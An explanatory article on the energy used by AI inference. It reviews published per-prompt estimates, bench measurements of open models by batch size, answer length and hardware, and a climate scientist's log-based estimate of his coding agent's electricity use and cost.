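Unusual requests can use far more energy. Oviedo and colleagues put the median at 3.91 Wh when a model writes around 5,000 tokens, as reasoning models often do. Epoch AI calculated 2.5 Wh for an input of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh for 100,000. However, the formula that Krupp and colleagues fitted to a smaller model gives only about 2 Wh for the longer input. Peters (2025) mentions an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5. An extreme request might use that much, but it would not be typical of ordinary chat.

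### Where the 3 Wh figure came from

Many articles and papers state that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. The figure comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), which derives it in two ways.

One estimate was based on a comparison with search. The chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had remarked that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries multiplied Google's figure for the energy used by a search, 0.3 Wh, by ten to get 3 Wh. But the chairman's remark was about money rather than energy, and the search figure dated from 2009.

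The other estimate was based on hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. Running around the clock at their full power of 6.5 kW each, these servers would use 564 MWh a day. Dividing that by 195 million daily requests gives 2.9 Wh, which de Vries described as the most a request would use. People who repeated the number often left out that it was a maximum.

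Epoch AI traced most of the error to the length of the answers. SemiAnalysis had assumed 2,000 output tokens per request, or about 1,500 words, while a large collection of real chats averaged under 300 tokens. It had also assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, while Epoch AI assumed 100 billion. Using Epoch AI's figure of 500 tokens cuts the energy estimate by a factor of four, and using the smaller model cuts it by a further 1.75, for a combined factor of seven. Newer chips and a more realistic power draw account for the rest of the difference.

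Oviedo and colleagues found that several other prominent estimates were 4 to 20 times too high, mainly because they assumed or tested a chip serving one request at a time. These included the IEA's 2025 estimates for two open models, Mixtral 8x22B (about 1.25 Wh, compared with 0.06 Wh in the simulation) and DeepSeek-R1 (2.25 Wh, compared with 0.63 Wh).

The 3 Wh estimate may not have been far too high for 2023. Google's own numbers imply that its median prompt still used about 8 Wh in May 2024. De Vries's method was weak, but some chatbots of the time may have used 3 Wh per prompt, and the estimate became badly wrong partly because the technology improved.

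### From one prompt to all of them

The Decoder called Google's comparison with nine seconds of television classic PR, because the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts a day. This objection concerns how Google presents the number and does not make the measurement wrong. But people often wrongly use the figure to estimate total energy, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean, and Google published only the median. A total has to include the small share of prompts, those with many tokens or sent to little-used models, that take a disproportionate amount of energy. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to limit the influence of those prompts.

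In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a billion ordinary queries a day would need 0.73 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice the median of 0.31 Wh. Part of the difference comes from an allowance for spare machines and networking, and the rest comes from long answers. If a tenth of the queries were long ones of about 5,000 tokens, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh, while the median would rise much less.

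Even so, ordinary chat would remain a small load. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that, with further efficiency gains, 10 billion queries a day, about the number of web searches, would use 1.2 TWh a year. Their baseline, without those gains, implies 2.7 TWh. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional search with a simple AI query would use under 4 TWh, less than 1% of what data centres use.

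According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), Google's total electricity use reached a record in 2025 because the company added AI infrastructure faster than its data centres became more efficient. The total covers training, search, video and cloud customers as well as chatbot prompts, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the prompts.

### Carbon and water

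Much of the criticism of Google's paper is about its figures for carbon and water. The paper calculates both by multiplying its energy measurement by another number, so they can be misleading even if the energy figure of 0.24 Wh is correct.

Google reported 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per median prompt. This uses market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys under contract. On that basis, Google's electricity caused 94 grams per kWh in 2024. The grids that supplied its data centres averaged 345 grams, which better describes the power plants running nearby. With the grid average, the figure for a prompt would be about 0.09 grams, as AI Singapore points out.

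The water figure of 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, counts only water that evaporates while cooling Google's data centres. TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* criticises the paper for ignoring the water that power plants use, which Mytton says is the larger part. Earlier research, which included that water and covered older models, estimated 10 to 50 millilitres per response. Someone studying a region's water supply would need a figure that includes power plants, but it doesn't affect the electricity bill.

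### What companies have disclosed since

No developer appears to have published a comparable measurement since August 2025. A month before Google's paper, the French company Mistral released a life-cycle study that reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that the disclosures from OpenAI, Google and Mistral are hard to compare because they use different boundaries, workloads and units.

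Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the 33-fold fall, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Science News reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had data on their energy use but did not share it. A year later, Fast Company's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* still described Google's number as one of the few public estimates. The article is about a scientist who had to work out his coding agent's energy use from his own logs.

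In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of models whose developers do not allow direct measurement. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on open models, and it bases its estimate for each closed model on the open ones that perform most like it. The *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so it compares energy per token and leaves out the extra energy a model uses when it writes longer answers. Its default PUE is 1.45, whereas Google's data centres average 1.09. That difference alone would raise an estimate for Gemini by a third.

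## Open models on a test bench: the ML.ENERGY measurements

Google did not say which models its figure was based on or how long their answers were. With open models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run, researchers can run controlled tests, changing the model, chip or workload one at a time.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues measured the energy use of 46 such models on two types of Nvidia chip, the H100 and the newer B200. They run the ML.ENERGY Initiative at the University of Michigan. Their seven tasks were conversation, graduate-level science problems, code completion, questions about images, questions about videos, image generation and video generation. They varied the number of chips and the batch size for each model, which gave 1,858 configurations. Unlike Google's data, the results are on a public leaderboard, which The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's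 *Release* (2026) describes.

### How the bench works

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs keep a running count of the energy they use. The group's software, Zeus, reads this count before and after each workload, so the tests need no external meter and other laboratories with the same chip can repeat them.

Producing a realistic load is harder. The requests in a batch start and finish at different times, so nobody can read off the energy of a single one. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, explain how the group deals with this. They submit all the prompts at once and count only the period when the batch is full. This leaves out the beginning and end of the test, when the chip has fewer requests to share its energy between. The calculation is:

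energy per answer = (energy used while the batch is full ÷ tokens written in that time) × average tokens per answer

Estimates based on a chip's rated power can be further off for inference than for training. For one small coding model on an H100, such an estimate was 4.1 times the measured energy. Text generation draws well below the rated power, while image generation comes much closer to it.

### One model at two batch sizes

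Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32 billion parameters and fits on a single B200 GPU. The table shows its measured energy per token and the electricity cost at the 8.34 cents per kWh used earlier. Both figures cover only the GPU.

| Task and batch size | Energy per token | Tokens per answer | Energy per answer | Electricity for a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
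| Conversation, 128 requests | 0.209 J | 627 | 131 J (0.036 Wh) | $3.00 |
| Conversation, 512 requests | 0.151 J | 627 | 95 J (0.026 Wh) | $2.20 |
| Science problems, 128 requests | 0.312 J | 7,035 | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) | $51 |

Increasing the batch size from 128 requests to 512 cuts the energy used for the same conversation by 28%. The chip reads about 64 gigabytes of parameters at each decoding step, and a larger batch spreads the energy used for that read over more tokens.

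Batching also spreads the power that a chip draws even when idle over more requests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The 1/W Law*, cite ML.ENERGY's readings for an H100, which drew about 300 watts with one request and 600 watts with 128 at once. Power per request therefore fell by a factor of about 64. Energy per token falls by less, because each step takes longer in a larger batch, but the saving is still large.

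Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five across the models they tested. The saving levels off once the chip is fully busy, which happened at a batch size of around 512 requests for one of the coding models. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model running on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient when it ran out of memory.

Adding a chip can therefore save energy if it makes room for more requests. A single H100 running OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B had room for only 64 requests. Two H100s could hold 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. On the B200, which has more than twice the memory, one chip had room for 3,072 requests, and a second only added the work of passing data between them.

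Larger batches save energy but slow each answer. In a chat, this hardly matters as long as the text arrives faster than the user reads. A programmer usually needs the whole piece of code before using any of it, so a coding service has less room to save energy this way.

### Why reasoning takes so much more energy

On average across all the models, a conversational answer used 184 joules (0.05 Wh) and a science problem solved with step-by-step reasoning used 4,625 joules (1.28 Wh), 25 times as much. The reasoning answers were ten times as long, at about 7,000 tokens, and used 2.5 times as much energy per token.

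Qwen 3 32B can work with or without reasoning, which makes it possible to separate the causes. Its science answers used 23 times the energy of its conversational ones:

- They had 11 times as many tokens.
- Each token took 1.5 times as much energy at the same batch size, because the chip had to read a longer record of stored results.
- That record also filled the memory, which limited the batch to 128 requests instead of 512 and added a further factor of 1.4.

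The comparison changes both the task and whether reasoning is on. Turning on reasoning for an easy question would probably increase energy use by less than a factor of 23, because the question would require less reasoning.

Vellaisamy and colleagues found the same rise in energy per token when they lengthened answers directly. With 16 requests at a time, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.55 joules per token for 128-token answers and 2.36 joules per token for 8,192-token answers. They used fairly basic serving software, so the increase may be smaller in a commercial service.

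### Mixture-of-experts models and shorter numbers

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. The dense 32B model used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B A3B.

The saving is much smaller than the tenfold drop in parameters used, probably partly because the requests in a batch use different experts, so the chip still has to read many of them. All the experts also have to fit in memory. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 uses 22 billion parameters for each token, but it needs several GPUs and took more energy per token than the dense 32B model.

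Mixture-of-experts models use energy inefficiently when the chip is lightly loaded. With one request and a ten-token answer, Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 22.5 joules per token for OLMoE, which uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters. That was nine times as much as a one-billion-parameter dense model used. With 16 requests and a longer input, the ratio fell to 1.6. Sending tokens to different experts splits the computation into small pieces, and a single request doesn't provide enough of them to occupy the chip.

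Batch size also affects whether storing parameters in fewer bytes saves energy. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, in the BF16 format. The FP8 format uses one byte, which halves the data to move but adds conversion steps. In Chung and colleagues' tests with batches of 8 to 16 requests, FP8 used more energy than BF16 in all seven comparisons, typically 30% more. With batches of 65 to 256 requests, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, typically 11% less. Niu and colleagues found a larger saving of about 30% for Llama 3 405B, perhaps because moving parameters is such a large part of the work of running a model that size.

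A model's size and the length of its answers don't reliably predict its energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) reports tests on six kinds of hardware, from a consumer graphics card to an eight-GPU server, all with full batches. Ranking models by the number of tokens they wrote put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Of 82 combinations of model and settings, 61 used more energy than an alternative that scored at least as well, with a median excess of 2.6 to 4.8 times depending on the comparison. Many operators could presumably save more energy by changing models than by tuning the one they have.

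### Images and video

Questions about images or video take more energy than questions about text alone. In three Qwen 3 models, adding an image to the prompt multiplied energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding a video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. An extra part of the model has to turn the image or video into tokens, and those tokens take up memory.

For the smallest of the three models, the main delay came from the server's ordinary processors (CPUs), which have to cut each image or video into tiles before the GPU can process it. They could not keep up, so the GPU was idle much of the time despite having memory to spare, and a faster GPU would only have been idle for longer.

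Most image and video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps. Each step processes the whole picture, so the number of steps can affect energy use more than the number of parameters. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28.

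A video model has to generate many frames, so one clip took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules (7 to 322 Wh), ten to a hundred times as much as an image. HunyuanVideo used the most energy, for a clip of 129 frames, or about five seconds. That clip used as much GPU energy as 6,300 average conversational answers, and the electricity would cost about 2.7 cents. A company can ignore the electricity cost of free chat answers but would have to budget for it if it offered free video.

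### How energy grows with context length

The context is all the text a model takes into account, including what it has already written. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) measured how context length affects the energy used by decode alone. They ran four small models on an Nvidia A100, ten times in each configuration, with contexts of 128 to 1,800 tokens.

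With one request at a time, energy per output token rose by 17% to 18% in two of the models and by 3% to 4% in the other two. The difference comes from attention, which runs several "heads" in parallel. In the first two models, each head has its own stored results, and the chip reads all of them for every new token. In the other two, each group of heads shares one set, and one of these models also uses only a limited stretch of the preceding text. The time per token barely changed, so the extra energy came from higher power draw.

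These increases look small mainly because the chip was serving one request at a time. In the same study's tests with eight requests at once, context had a far larger effect.

| Model | Attention | Increase with 1 request | Increase with 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Separate stored results for each head | 18% | 146% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Separate stored results for each head | 17% | 145% |
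| Gemma-2-2B | Shared between heads | 4% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Shared, with a limited look back | 3% | 39% |

Requests in a batch share the energy used to read the model's parameters, but each has its own stored results. A larger batch reduces the parameter-reading energy per request, so the context accounts for more of what remains. Commercial services run much larger batches, so the context probably matters more to their energy use than it does in the single-request measurements.

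A context of 1,800 tokens is also short for current models. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of longer contexts, up to 128,000 tokens, for Llama 3.1 70B and conclude that tokens per joule halve each time the context doubles, because the chip can handle only half as many requests at once while drawing nearly the same power. From 2,000 tokens to 128,000, efficiency falls 40-fold.

This result comes from published power data, not new measurements. It assumes that requests fill the space reserved for them, which short chats do not. At the longest contexts, the paper's own figures show a fall closer to a factor of 1.7 per doubling, because a chip with few requests draws less power. The practical advice still seems sound. The paper estimates that sending short requests to machines set up for short contexts would give about 2.5 times as many tokens per joule, compared with 1.7 times from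 replacing H100s with B200s.

Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, combine input and output length in one formula for the energy per output token, where I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens:

energy per output token = a + bI²/O + cI + dI/O + eO + f/O

The constants a to f are fitted to each model. The terms divided by O are the energy of prefill and start-up, spread over the answer. The terms cI and eO come from reading a longer record for each new token. For models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s, the formula's average error was under 2%.

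The least efficient combination of lengths, a long input with a very short answer, used 33 times as much energy per token as the most efficient. A longer answer still takes more energy in total. Multiplying the formula by the output length, O, gives the energy of the whole request. The result has the same terms as the formula that Krupp and colleagues fitted to Mistral-Small, plus a term for the square of the output length.

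### Tests that serve one request at a time

Many published tests run one request at a time because that is simple and easy to repeat. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, does this for its AI Energy Score. The results can greatly overstate the energy a commercial service uses. In tests by Chkir and colleagues, Mistral-7B used 3.93 joules per token with one short request and 0.55 with eight at once, a sevenfold drop. Qwen 3 32B, which has over four times as many parameters, used only 0.151 joules per token in a batch of 512, partly because of a newer chip and better software. Gaps like these account for much of the 4-to-20-fold overestimates that Oviedo and colleagues found in earlier work.

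Single-request tests can also rank models' energy use in the wrong order. They make mixture-of-experts models and FP8 look less efficient than they are in a busy service. In the 2025 benchmark, Chung and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3 Small could use less energy than Phi-3 Mini at large batch sizes, despite having nearly twice the parameters. Mini's stored results take three times as much memory, so fewer requests fit on the chip.

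Batching should also narrow the gap between the energy used by output and input tokens. A large batch greatly reduces the energy per output token but does little for long inputs, so the ratio of about 750 that Ruf and Detyniecki found for single requests is probably far lower in a commercial service. They leave the effect of batching for further work.

### Why a home computer often uses more

A model on a home computer usually serves one person, so the energy used to read its parameters isn't shared among several users' tokens. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) calculates an example from Apple's figures for the Mac Studio desktop computer. The M5 Ultra version draws about 300 watts at peak and generates 19.7 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. That is at most about 15 joules per token, or about 2 Wh for a 500-token answer.

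This is 100 times the 0.151 joules that Qwen 3 32B used on a B200, but the comparison overstates the gap. The Mac's figure covers the whole computer at peak power, which Apple measured with a context of 65,536 tokens. Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.44 for the rest of the data centre raises the B200's figure to 0.37 joules and cuts the gap to a factor of 40. Home users also tend to store parameters in four bits instead of sixteen, which Adolf expects to cut energy use by a factor of three to four. The Mac would then use 10 to 14 times as much energy per token as the data centre.

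Other comparisons give smaller gaps. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per query for large open models on a Mac Studio, 3.7 to 6.4 times its figure of 1.6 Wh for cloud models. But the cloud figure is based on an assumed 7.2 joules per token, 23 times what Qwen 3 32B used for reasoning. Although the cloud models were probably much larger than Qwen, the true gap could still be wider than the study's estimate.

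*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports that cloud chips scored at least 1.4 times as high as local chips running the same models. The score is accuracy divided by power rather than energy, so a slow chip can score as well as a fast one that draws the same power, even though the slow one uses more energy per answer.

The home computer can still use less energy if a small model is good enough for a task that a cloud service would give to a very large one. The cost of electricity is unlikely to decide anyone's choice between them, because even at 25 cents per kWh, three times the data-centre price, a 2 Wh answer costs 0.05 cents.

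### From the bench to a real service

The ML.ENERGY readings cover only the GPU. Based on the energy shares that Chung and colleagues cite, everything else in the data centre would add 40% to 100% to the GPU figure. Epoch AI's multiplier would add more.

The bench also leaves out idle machines, because its batches are always full. Many of the comparisons use the setting that consumed the least energy, which a service that promises fast replies might not be able to use. The results are therefore closer to the best an operator could achieve than to what one would see on a typical day.

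The benchmark cannot include the leading closed models. It also has no agent tasks. Its averages count every open model equally, regardless of how many people use it, so the 0.05 Wh for a conversational answer is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Gemini. Google's accelerators alone used 0.14 Wh for the median Gemini prompt. The measurements are much better evidence of how energy use changes with batch size, answer length or type of model than of how much energy a particular service uses.

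### How quickly chips improve

Chung and colleagues compared the energy use of the B200 and H100 chips at the same limits on delay. For text, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The median saving was 15% for images and only 4% for video. The H100 sometimes used less energy when the limit was strict, because several H100s sharing the work could run a larger batch within the limit than one or two B200s could. It also used less energy for some small image models that left much of the larger B200 unused.

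Over the longer term, the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has doubled every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, the same computation takes about a fifth of the energy after five years and a thirtieth after ten. Epoch AI still used the 40% annual figure in 2026.

The trend describes the most calculations a chip can do per joule, and actual savings can be smaller. Nvidia announced the H100 and the B200 two years apart, so the trend would predict half the energy per token, but the median saving for text was 35%. Memory explains part of the shortfall, because decode depends on how fast the chip can read data. The B200 reads data 2.4 times as fast as the H100, but its maximum power is 43% higher, so it reads only 1.7 times as fast per watt. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because image and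 video generation depend more on calculation and saved even less energy.

For an operator who cannot get a larger grid connection, these savings are worth more than the reduction in the electricity bill. A 35% cut in energy per token lets the operator produce 54% more text from the same power supply. Going from small batches to full ones raises output per watt by a factor of three to five, without new chips.

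## Eight weeks of a coding agent: Zeke Hausfather's logs

The ML.ENERGY tests left out agents, and no developer has published a measurement of how much energy agents use. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, estimated that energy from his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The results are in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026).

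Between 31 May and 25 July 2026, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts. To answer them, the agent made just over 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate is that this used 170 kWh of electricity, within a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times the 0.24 Wh that Google reported for a median chat prompt. He used 3 kWh on an average day, about a tenth of what an American household uses, and 11 kWh on the busiest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis.

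Hausfather inferred his energy use from token counts. Claude Code saves a record of every session on the user's computer, including the number of tokens in each call. The log repeats a call's token count on several lines, so adding up the lines gives a total about 2.2 times too high. Claude helped with the analysis, and its first estimate was also double the correct figure because the files were stored twice. Hausfather noticed this error only because the numbers seemed too large.

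### Why an agent reads so much

An agent works in a loop. It sends the model the whole record of the task: its instructions, descriptions of the tools it can use, the user's messages, and every file and test result so far. The model returns the next action, such as opening a file. The user's computer carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and sends the whole record back to the model.

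In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, the software developer Simon Couch (2026) gives the example of asking Claude Code to familiarise itself with a project, which takes one short sentence but sets off five or ten very long queries. The instructions and tool descriptions take up almost 20,000 tokens before the user types anything.

If the record starts with S tokens and grows by d tokens at each step, the model reads this many tokens over n steps:

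tokens read = nS + d × n(n − 1)/2

If an agent's record starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 400 at each step, the agent reads about 590,000 tokens in 24 steps, although the record never reaches 30,000. In 240 steps, it reads 16 million, nearly 28 times as many. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) likewise finds that a growing record can make energy use rise faster than the number of steps, and that processing this record often takes more energy than anything else in a system of several agents. Its calculations leave out caching between calls, so they probably overstate the effect in commercial services.

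Hausfather's calls averaged nearly 230,000 tokens. Of these, 96% were cache reads, 3.6% were new input, such as a file the agent had just opened, and 0.4%, or about 900 tokens, were the model's output.

### From tokens to kilowatt-hours

The estimate depends mainly on how much energy a cache read takes. Hausfather's main method uses energy factors from Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed. For a large cloud provider, they propose 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens, 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens and a PUE of 1.10. Hausfather added a factor r, the energy of a cache read as a share of the energy of fresh input:

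energy (Wh) = 1.10 × (0.32 × new input + 0.32 × r × cache reads + 0.96 × output), with tokens in thousands

| Cache read as a share of fresh input | Cache reads | New input | Output | Total | Per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 kWh | 41 kWh | 14 kWh | 65 kWh | 57 Wh |
| 10% | 108 kWh | 41 kWh | 14 kWh | 162 kWh | 143 Wh |
| 25% | 270 kWh | 41 kWh | 14 kWh | 325 kWh | 285 Wh |

These totals differ slightly from Hausfather's because they are based on rounded percentages. Without caching, the same work would have used about 1,135 kWh, seven times the middle estimate.

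Hausfather chose 10% because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cache reads. But prices are weak evidence of energy use. If Anthropic halved its price for cache reads, his estimated total would fall to about 108 kWh by the same reasoning, even with no change in the hardware.

The other factors are uncertain too. Bistline and colleagues derived them from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming that the median Gemini prompt involved about 500 tokens and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. If the prompt involved 1,000 tokens, every figure in the table would halve. Couch cites an analysis that puts the ratio of energy per output token to energy per input token at about 15. With that ratio and the same 0.24 Wh and 500 tokens, Hausfather's middle estimate would fall to about 72 kWh.

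Some errors make the estimate too low. Google's 0.24 Wh figure probably describes a fairly small model, whereas coding agents tend to use large ones. Bistline and colleagues also warn that assuming a fixed amount of energy per token will tend to undercount the energy used by long inputs. They also multiply by PUE, which makes the estimate slightly too high because Google's figure already includes cooling and power losses.

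Hausfather's estimate can also be checked with the formula that Krupp and colleagues fitted to Mistral-Small, which doesn't rely on prices or on Google's figures. For 14,000 calls of average length, counting prefill only for the new tokens, the formula gives about 39 kWh at the GPU. Multiplying by 1.72 for Google's overheads brings this to 67 kWh. The average call is slightly longer than any they tested. Their GPUs also served one request at a time, which raises the figure, while Claude is probably a much larger model, which would raise the true energy use. Still, the result is close to the bottom of Hausfather's range, so his estimate seems to be of the right order of magnitude.

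Hausfather also estimated the energy using Couch's factors and claude-carbon, a tool that infers energy from Anthropic's prices. All the results fell between roughly 70 and 330 kWh. The central estimates from all three methods assume that reading a token from cache takes about 10% as much energy as processing a fresh input token. An error in that share would skew all three in the same direction, although Hausfather calls the methods independent. The figures exclude the energy used to train the model.

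### Why other estimates differ

Couch estimated that his median Claude Code session used 41 Wh. Hausfather's used about 600 Wh, nearly 15 times as much, mainly because it involved more work. Couch's median session had 24 calls and 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had over a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, partly because he used several agents at once for large data analyses. Couch's session comes to 69 Wh per million tokens, and Hausfather's total use comes to 53 Wh per million.

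Couch based his factors on Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a chatbot query with 100,000 input tokens, then used Anthropic's prices to divide the energy among input, output and cache reads. He calls the result napkin math and the use of price ratios "pretty silly". The Krupp formula gives about 2 Wh for a query of that length on a smaller model, so Couch's factors may well be too high.

Hausfather checked his energy estimate against one for all of Anthropic's inference. His usage came to about 75 Wh for each dollar of tokens at list price. Applied to Anthropic's annual revenue, then about $10 billion, this implies 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI separately estimated more than 80 megawatts. The check is loose because many customers pay by subscription and may get more tokens for each dollar, but it makes it less likely that Hausfather's estimate is off by a factor of ten.

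Bistline and colleagues estimate that a task with 5 to 50 model calls uses 50 to 500 Wh, or about 10 Wh per call. Hausfather's calls averaged 12 Wh and Couch's averaged 1.7 Wh. The similarity to Hausfather's figure is partly luck, because Bistline and colleagues scaled up a chatbot's energy use with results from Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, and they say in their paper that the Score's single-request tests overstate energy use.

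News reports in July 2026 said that agents use 136 times as much electricity as a chatbot. That number comes from *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which measured GPU energy directly. The study compared ordinary chat with agents answering questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. One agent, Reflexion, reviews its failed attempts and tries again, while another, LATS, explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the best.

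| Model and method | Correct answers | GPU energy per question | Multiple of one chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 41.5 Wh | 131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LATS | 80% | 22.8 Wh | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 348 Wh | 137 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LATS | 82% | 158 Wh | 62 |

The 136-fold figure is for the agent that used the most energy. The small model with LATS answered more questions correctly using a fifteenth of the energy. Kim and colleagues chose the most accurate settings for each method, at which point extra work was barely improving accuracy. In one test of Reflexion, an extra 8.7 seconds of work raised accuracy by four percentage points, but a similar gain later took another 269.5 seconds.

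Kim and colleagues also ran one question at a time, so even their chat baseline on the 70B model took 2.55 Wh, ten times Google's figure. Running questions this way matters a lot for agents because the GPU is idle while a tool runs, which took up as much as 54.5% of the total time in some tests. A commercial operator would use those gaps to serve other customers. When Kim and colleagues ran many Wikipedia questions at once with a simpler agent, the system answered 25 times as many per second. They did not report how much energy that test used, but the amount per question must have fallen substantially.

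They then multiplied the 348 Wh by 13.7 billion queries a day, roughly the number of Google searches, and got 199 gigawatts, almost half of average American electricity demand. With the small model and LATS, the same calculation gives 13 gigawatts. A summary from KAIST, the South Korean university where they work, describes the 70-billion-parameter model as comparable to today's commercial services, but the paper calls it orders of magnitude smaller than the largest models. The 199 gigawatts is therefore better read as a warning about wasteful agents than as a forecast.

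*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens eight models used when they attempted 500 real software problems, four times each. An average problem took 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in one step. The paper did not measure energy, which would rise by much less because most of the extra tokens are cache reads. Hausfather's average prompt used about 2,800 times as many tokens as a simple chat exchange, but only around 600 times as much energy.

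| Source | Unit of work | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausfather | One prompt, about 12 calls | 150 Wh | Counted tokens, assumed energy per token |
| Hausfather | Median session, over 100 calls | 600 Wh | Same |
| Couch | Median session, 24 calls | 41 Wh | Counted tokens, assumed energy per token |
| Bistline and colleagues | Task with 5 to 50 calls | 50–500 Wh | Scaled up from a chatbot |
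| Kim and colleagues | One multi-step question | 23–348 Wh | Measured GPU energy, no batching |

Much of the energy agents use may not improve their results. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on the same problem peaked at a moderate number of tokens. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Models also tended to keep going on problems they could not solve. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, even though Kimi-K2 had the lowest accuracy of the eight models. A better agent could therefore save a lot of electricity without better chips.

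### Electricity and the list price

At 8.34 cents per kWh, Hausfather's 170 kWh cost about $14. His range of 70 to 330 kWh gives $6 to $28.

Buying the same tokens would have cost far more. Couch recorded Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.5, its largest model in January 2026, four months before Hausfather's logs begin. New input written to the cache cost 25% more than ordinary input.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
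|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3,072 million | $0.50 | $1,536 |
| New input, written to the cache | 115 million | $6.25 | $720 |
| Output | 13 million | $25 | $320 |
| Total | 3,200 million | | $2,576 |

The list price was therefore about 180 times the cost of the electricity. Most of the difference went on chips, buildings, staff, research and profit. The ratio ranges from 95 to 475 across the three cache-read assumptions. Prices for newer models may have differed by the summer, but probably not by enough to matter here. SemiAnalysis put agent work on the later Opus 4.7 at about $1 per million tokens, which would make the bill $3,200.

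An average prompt used 1.2 cents of electricity and would have cost $2.26 at these prices. If electricity had cost twice as much and Anthropic had passed on the whole increase, the eight-week bill would have risen by $14, or about half a percent. Caching made a much larger difference. The bill would have been over $16,000 if every token read had been charged at the full input price.

Electricity matters more when customers pay a flat monthly fee. A customer who uses an agent as heavily as Hausfather costs the operator about $8 a month in electricity, which could be a noticeable part of the income from a cheap subscription. Providers have good reason to limit how much agent work a subscription covers, though the shortage of chips is probably a stronger reason than the cost of electricity.

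Customers who pay by the token have trouble predicting the cost. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs at the same problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The agents predicted their own token use poorly, and all of them underestimated it. For a business deciding whether to adopt an agent, this uncertainty about cost is far larger than the effect of any likely change in electricity prices.

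### If agents did a large share of paid work

Hausfather uses agents much more than most people do. Total demand could become very large if agents took over a substantial share of paid work, and an engineer's model published online in 2026 tries to estimate how large. It starts from the number of human workdays that AI would replace or add, and works from the price of tokens back to electricity:

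energy = workdays × tokens per workday × price per token × share of the price spent on running the model × electricity's share of that spending ÷ price per kWh

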